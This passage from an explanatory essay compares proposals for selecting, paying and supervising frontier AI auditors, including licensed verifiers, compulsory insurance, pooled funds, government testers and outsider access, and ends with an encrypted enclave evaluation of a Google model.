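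OpenAI told its critics that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), thought the four were good choices and credited the company for acting voluntarily. But he concluded that the scheme fell short of Altman's promise, and noted that OpenAI tied it to the White House accord without mentioning the promise.

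The evaluators have a reason to accept narrow terms even if the fee is small or nil. They can't see an unreleased model without the developer's permission, which gives developers some of the influence that fees gave the rating agencies' clients. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to keep on good terms with developers so that they will be asked back. Bauer-Kahan has heard the same from evaluators and wonders what they avoid saying. Even a non-profit that takes no money from developers can have a lot to lose by offending one, so G in the reputation argument should include lost access as well as lost fees.

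The four may publish their findings after OpenAI has removed confidential information. Companies have real secrets, and bond issuers also remove confidential material from rating reports. But a reader can't judge a report without knowing what kind of material is missing. SB 813 requires IVOs to describe and justify what they cut from their annual reports to the state, but not what they cut from their reports on developers.

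## Proposals to change who chooses and pays AI auditors

Academics, campaigners and companies have proposed several other ways to choose, pay and supervise AI auditors. Some would improve auditors' incentives, while others would improve their competence or access to evidence. Improving one can leave the others unchanged. For example, KPMG had the incentive and skill to settle whether Wirecard's cash existed, but lacked the documents.

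| Proposal | Who would choose the auditor | Who would pay | What it would mainly change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Licensed private verifiers | The developer, from a government list | The developer | Competence, and incentives if the government revokes licences |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer, which the developer chooses | The developer, through its premium | Incentives |
| One firm that audits and places insurance | The developer | The developer and the insurers | Incentives, in part |
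| A pooled fund | The fund | All large developers together | Incentives |
| Government testing | The government | Taxpayers | Incentives, and access if the law compels it |
| Evaluators living on donations | The evaluator, if the developer lets it in | Donors | Incentives, in part |
| Professional rules | No change | No change | Competence and some conflicts of interest |
| Open outside access | Outsiders choose what to examine | Their employers or donors | Access |

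### Licensed private verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) would let companies keep hiring and paying their checkers, but only from private firms that the government licenses. The government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, and license firms that can show their methods achieve it. Every company in the field would have to hire one of these firms but could switch between them. The firms would compete on price and efficiency, and one that missed the government's target could lose its licence.

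Hadfield and Clark's proposal aims mainly to bring more technical expertise into AI regulation. They doubt that governments can recruit enough engineers to keep technical rules for AI up to date, and think a guaranteed market would draw investors and engineers into the work. Clark works at Anthropic, which would be a client under such a scheme.

Fathom, a non-profit that takes no corporate donations, turned a version of the idea into a model law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025), written while Ball was a fellow at Fathom, proposes voluntary certification that would bring protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of a model. Since then, Fathom has called in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* for checks to be compulsory where a catastrophe is possible and voluntary for lesser harms.

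The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, follows much the same plan. According to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office, the Commerce Department would license IVOs, and each very large developer would have to retain one and give it access to unredacted material. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, says other large developers would only have to get a certificate, from a checker that needs no licence, that they had followed their chosen safety framework. In September the bill was still pending in a House committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*.

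One objection is that developers will shop for a lenient verifier, as banks shopped for ratings. Fathom replies that the government can revoke the licence of a verifier whose work proves inadequate in practice. But Weil (2026) points out in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that this requires officials who can second-guess technical judgements and withstand pressure from powerful companies. A government with such officials would have less need for private verifiers.

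By the reputation argument, a licence would deter a verifier from approving a client it should refuse only if the verifier were likely enough to lose the licence for doing so. Suppose a verifier has n equally profitable clients. Refusing one would lose it 1/n of its future profits, and losing its licence would lose it all of them, so refusing is more profitable only if the chance of losing the licence is above 1/n. That is 5 per cent for a verifier with 20 clients and 50 per cent for one with two. Two clients may be a realistic number, because only a handful of companies train the most powerful models. Hadfield and Clark concede that two or three developers could hardly support a competitive market of verifiers.

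Officials would also rarely learn from actual disasters that a verifier had been careless. If it approved ten models a year, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, the first disaster would come after 100 years on average. For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark would therefore have a panel of experts judge the verifiers' methods. That could work, but only if the government paid for a good panel. As a warning, they cite American oversight of Boeing, which was badly underfunded before the two 737 MAX crashes. Licensing looks more promising for frequent harms, such as bias in hiring software, because officials could compare verifiers' records.

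According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, an earlier draft of the bill gave IVOs a liability shield. This would have reduced the legal risk of being lenient. Hadfield and Clark count the rating agencies' legal protection among the reasons the agencies failed.

### Making an insurer pay for mistakes

Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, proposes replacing the verifier with an insurer. The law would require each large developer to insure itself, up to a set amount, against claims for the harm it causes. The developer would choose the insurer and pay the premium, but the insurer would check the developer, or hire specialists to do so, and could require fixes as a condition of cover. Officials would set the minimum cover and make sure the insurer could pay, without having to judge any AI model.

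Moody's did not have to compensate investors each time a security it had rated AAA failed. An insurer would have to pay claims if it underestimated a developer's risk and would lose business if it overestimated the risk, so Weil expects competition to reward accuracy.

Weil's main precedent is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical products. Fire insurers backed its founding in 1894 because they were paying for buildings that burned down. Manufacturers now pay UL themselves, and he thinks this works because the people who buy a toaster are usually the ones it would hurt. An AI system that attacks a company's computers may harm neither its developer nor its user, so he doesn't expect AI customers to demand strict testing in the same way.

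Many insurers don't want to insure AI yet. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked regulators to let them limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* attributes insurers' reluctance to a lack of information about which models their customers use and whether the promised safeguards exist.

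Weil answers that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a record of losses, and that they can charge more when they are unsure. A developer could then lower its premium by letting the insurer see more. But CSIS gives the example of cyber insurance, a market that took about 20 years to mature and in which insurers never built a way to verify their customers' security. An insurer with money at stake has a reason to learn how to check AI, but may find it easier to raise the price.

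Catastrophes are a harder problem, because an insurer can't lose more than it has promised to pay. In this example, the probabilities are invented, each policy pays at most $5 billion, and the catastrophe costs as much as Covid-19 cost the United States, according to an estimate that Weil cites.

| Event | Chance in a year | Damage | Average damage a year | Average cost to the insurer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
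| Ordinary accident | 10% | $200m | $20m | $20m |
| Large accident | 1% | $5bn | $50m | $50m |
| Catastrophe | 0.01% | $16tn | $1.6bn | $0.5m |

The catastrophe accounts for about 96 per cent of the average damage but less than 1 per cent of the insurer's costs, so an insurer could ignore it and still set nearly the right premium.

Weil agrees that an insurer facing such risks has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the worst dangers. He also argues that the precautions that prevent ordinary losses, such as stronger containment during tests, make catastrophes less likely. The Hugging Face attack supports this argument, since better containment might have prevented both that incident and something worse. The argument is weaker for a model that could help someone make a pathogen,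 because there may be no small accidents to learn from.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), written for LawAI, collects cases in which insurers reduced harm and cases in which they failed to. Trout concludes that insurance tends to help where the insured already had too little reason to be careful. For example, a homeowner who fireproofs a house also protects the neighbours, and an insurer that covers the whole street gains from both. Trout works at the AI Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in whether insurance reduces harm.

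To cover larger losses, a post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) proposes making every leading developer pay part of the bill for a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as American nuclear operators must after an accident at another reactor. Developers would then have a reason to watch each other. The audit firms that reviewed each other before 2002 had less reason to be strict, because they did not have to pay for each other's mistakes. But rival developers would probably resist showing each other their secrets.

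Trout (2024) proposes a government disaster insurance scheme that would charge developers a fee for each training run, based mainly on the computing power used. The fee would raise money for safety research, but two developers with equally large models would pay about the same even if one was far more careful. In *Reinsuring AI*, Stetler (2025) proposes combining compulsory private insurance with a second layer run by the industry.

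AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes catastrophe bonds, whose buyers pay in advance and lose their money if a defined disaster happens. This removes the risk that an insurer goes bankrupt and cannot pay. But the buyers would need someone to estimate how likely the disaster was, and the developer selling the bond would probably pay for that estimate too.

### A firm that both audits and insures

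The AI Underwriting Company (AIUC) already sells certificates for AI agents, such as customer-service chatbots. Its founders, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, described the business in *Underwriting Superintelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, whose host has invested in the company. AIUC reads a client's policies and sometimes its code, then tries to make the system misbehave. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests every quarter. Clients pay for it, and Kvist confirmed that the price runs from five to six figures.

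When the host asked how AIUC would avoid the rating agencies' race to the bottom, Kvist answered that insurance would give AIUC a financial stake that Moody's never had. AIUC plans to arrange policies on behalf of established insurers, which would pay it based on their profit from those policies. If its clients caused large losses, AIUC would earn much less or nothing from the insurance.

How well this works depends on the relative size of the two payments. Suppose AIUC earned $100,000 for certifying a product and up to $50,000 for arranging its insurance, and would lose the $50,000 if there were a large claim. If certifying a weak product raised the chance of such a claim by 10 percentage points, leniency would cost AIUC $5,000 on average but keep a client that pays $100,000 for certification. These figures are invented, but they show how a large fee could outweigh a small stake in the losses.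 AIUC would have no stake in the losses of a client that bought only the certificate.

Kvist added that insurers would drop AIUC after large losses and put it out of business. This is a stronger form of the reputation argument, because an insurer that pays the claims will notice bad certificates sooner than the buyers of AAA bonds did. The businesses that buy these agents also have reason to demand strict tests, since many of the failures would hurt them. The arrangement suits ordinary business software better than the most powerful models, whose worst failures would mostly hurt other people.

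Dattani also said that AIUC had helped one very small client add the safeguards AIUC's standard required and fix the faults its tests had found. That may have made the product safer, but AIUC was then partly certifying its own work, the same conflict Andersen had with the Raptors.

### A common fund that assigns the auditor

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, want to prevent another Enron by ensuring that an auditor's income doesn't depend on the client's goodwill. Leading AI companies would each pay about 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund. At the spending levels they assumed, each company would pay $10 million to $50 million, in the same range as the average audit fee of a large listed American company. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose and pay an assessor for each developer,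 and replace that assessor after a set period.

According to Fathom, Anthropic's policy framework calls for pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for a lenient evaluator, while OpenAI would have each developer hire its own auditor. California's expert report suggests that the state consider assigning auditors.

Paying auditors from a central pool and assigning them by lottery has the most direct experimental support of these proposals. Pollution auditors in Gujarat reported far more honestly under this arrangement. But the experiment also relied on second measurements, and it would be hard to measure an AI developer's safety a second time. Assigned auditors would also have guaranteed work, which was one objection to the Senate's plan for bond ratings.

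The fund would also depend on its contributors. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could convene the founding members and provide the first money. A company that disliked its assessor could stop paying, whereas American listed companies can't withhold the PCAOB's levy. Basing contributions on capital spending would also favour developers that rent their computers. A compulsory levy based on computing power used would solve both problems.

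Assigning assessors would not make them more skilled or give them access to the developer's files. Koivula and Tlaie therefore also propose approved methods, secure ways to examine models, and penalties for companies that retaliate.

### Government testers and evaluators who live on donations

Governments can also do the testing themselves. Britain set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, and the United States has a testing centre in the Commerce Department, CAISI. Neither country required developers to undergo these tests when Hadfield and Clark reviewed the field. A government tester doesn't depend on developers' fees, but it needs their cooperation unless it has a legal right of access.

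Public testers can miss problems even without a financial incentive to do so. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu et al., 2022) reports that NIST, the US standards agency, had tested commercial face-recognition systems for years without measuring whether they worked equally well for different groups. After academics found large differences, NIST measured them in 2019 and found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Governments may also be lenient because they want their own AI companies to succeed. BaFin was slow to doubt Wirecard while it was one of Germany's leading technology companies.

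Donations can free an evaluator from fees and politics. Philanthropists pay for much of today's independent AI testing, but Koivula and Tlaie call this money unpredictable and insufficient. They warn that refusing fees doesn't remove other ties to developers. An assessor's staff may own shares they can't yet sell in a developer they used to work for, or may hope to work for one later. Non-profits still depend on developers for access.

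### Rules for the profession

Some of these conflicts call for professional rules instead of a new source of money. The rules could require auditors to list their investments and former employers in a public register, wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits, and sell no other services to the companies they check. Raji and colleagues reviewed evidence from other trades that supports the ban on selling other services. Emissions-testing garages with more chances to sell drivers other services were more likely to pass cars that broke the limits. A study of nearly 17,000 factory inspections found that inspectors were more lenient at factories they had inspected before.

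A register is the weakest of these rules, because the advisers in the laboratory experiments admitted their bias but greatly underestimated it. Waiting periods are stricter, but they could make auditors less competent by excluding many of the few people who understand the most advanced models, since those people tend to have worked for a developer.

Raji and colleagues also favour an oversight board like the PCAOB and a professional body that trains and accredits AI auditors. Training seems to improve results. In one study, pairs of food inspectors looking at the same conditions disagreed about how to apply the health code 60 per cent of the time, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspections more accurate and consistent. Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation to a state licence, partly because studies of accountants found that changing licensing requirements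 had little effect on quality. Expelling members can also work as a penalty. The US food regulator may withdraw accreditation from an auditor that approved a supplier later linked to a disease outbreak.

### Letting outsiders in

Raji and colleagues observe that journalists, academics, campaigners and others with no contract with the company involved made many of the most important discoveries about harmful algorithms. Laws and bills up to 2022 mostly relied on checks that companies commissioned themselves. Raji and colleagues argue that an audit may be no better than an internal one if the company picks and pays the auditor, decides what the auditor may see and need not act on the result.

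A comparison of audits in fields from nursing homes to medical devices found that every system gave auditors some access to confidential information. AI had no equivalent, which the comparison described as the greatest weakness of AI auditing. Companies had instead sent legal threats to researchers who collected data on their own. Facebook threatened a New York University team studying its advertisements, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch.

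They proposed vetting outsiders and then giving them a legal right to examine systems, with some protection from lawsuits. The right would extend beyond universities to journalists, law firms and public-interest groups. One national register would collect complaints from the public to help auditors decide what to examine, and another would publish at least summaries of audit results.

The best objection is that a powerful model is more dangerous to share than a hiring tool. Each additional person with deep access increases the risk that someone will steal the model or learn how to misuse it. Outsiders may also have their own interests, as the short sellers who attacked Wirecard did. Raji and colleagues would limit the first risk by letting auditors query a system without holding a copy, as NIST does with face recognition, and by withdrawing the credentials of anyone who leaked or sold information.

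Since 2022, most of the access that developers have offered or lawmakers have proposed has been for auditors the developer accepted. The FRONTIER Act would open files to an IVO the developer retains, and OpenAI chose the four groups it gave access to. California will register auditors, but it has not set up the public register of audit results that Raji and colleagues wanted.

The technical obstacles have shrunk, however. In August 2026 AVERI, the institute where Brundage works, published a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models, that kept the model hidden from AVERI and the questions hidden from Google. According to MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the encrypted model and encrypted questions went into a secure enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose owner can't look inside. The hardware proved to both sides that it was running only the code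 they had approved, and AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions.

An evaluator can therefore test a model without being able to steal it, and the developer can't prepare by reading the questions. But the method tests only a model's answers, so it would not show how a developer trains its models or what worries its staff. Google also had to agree to the test, and a developer with something to hide could refuse.
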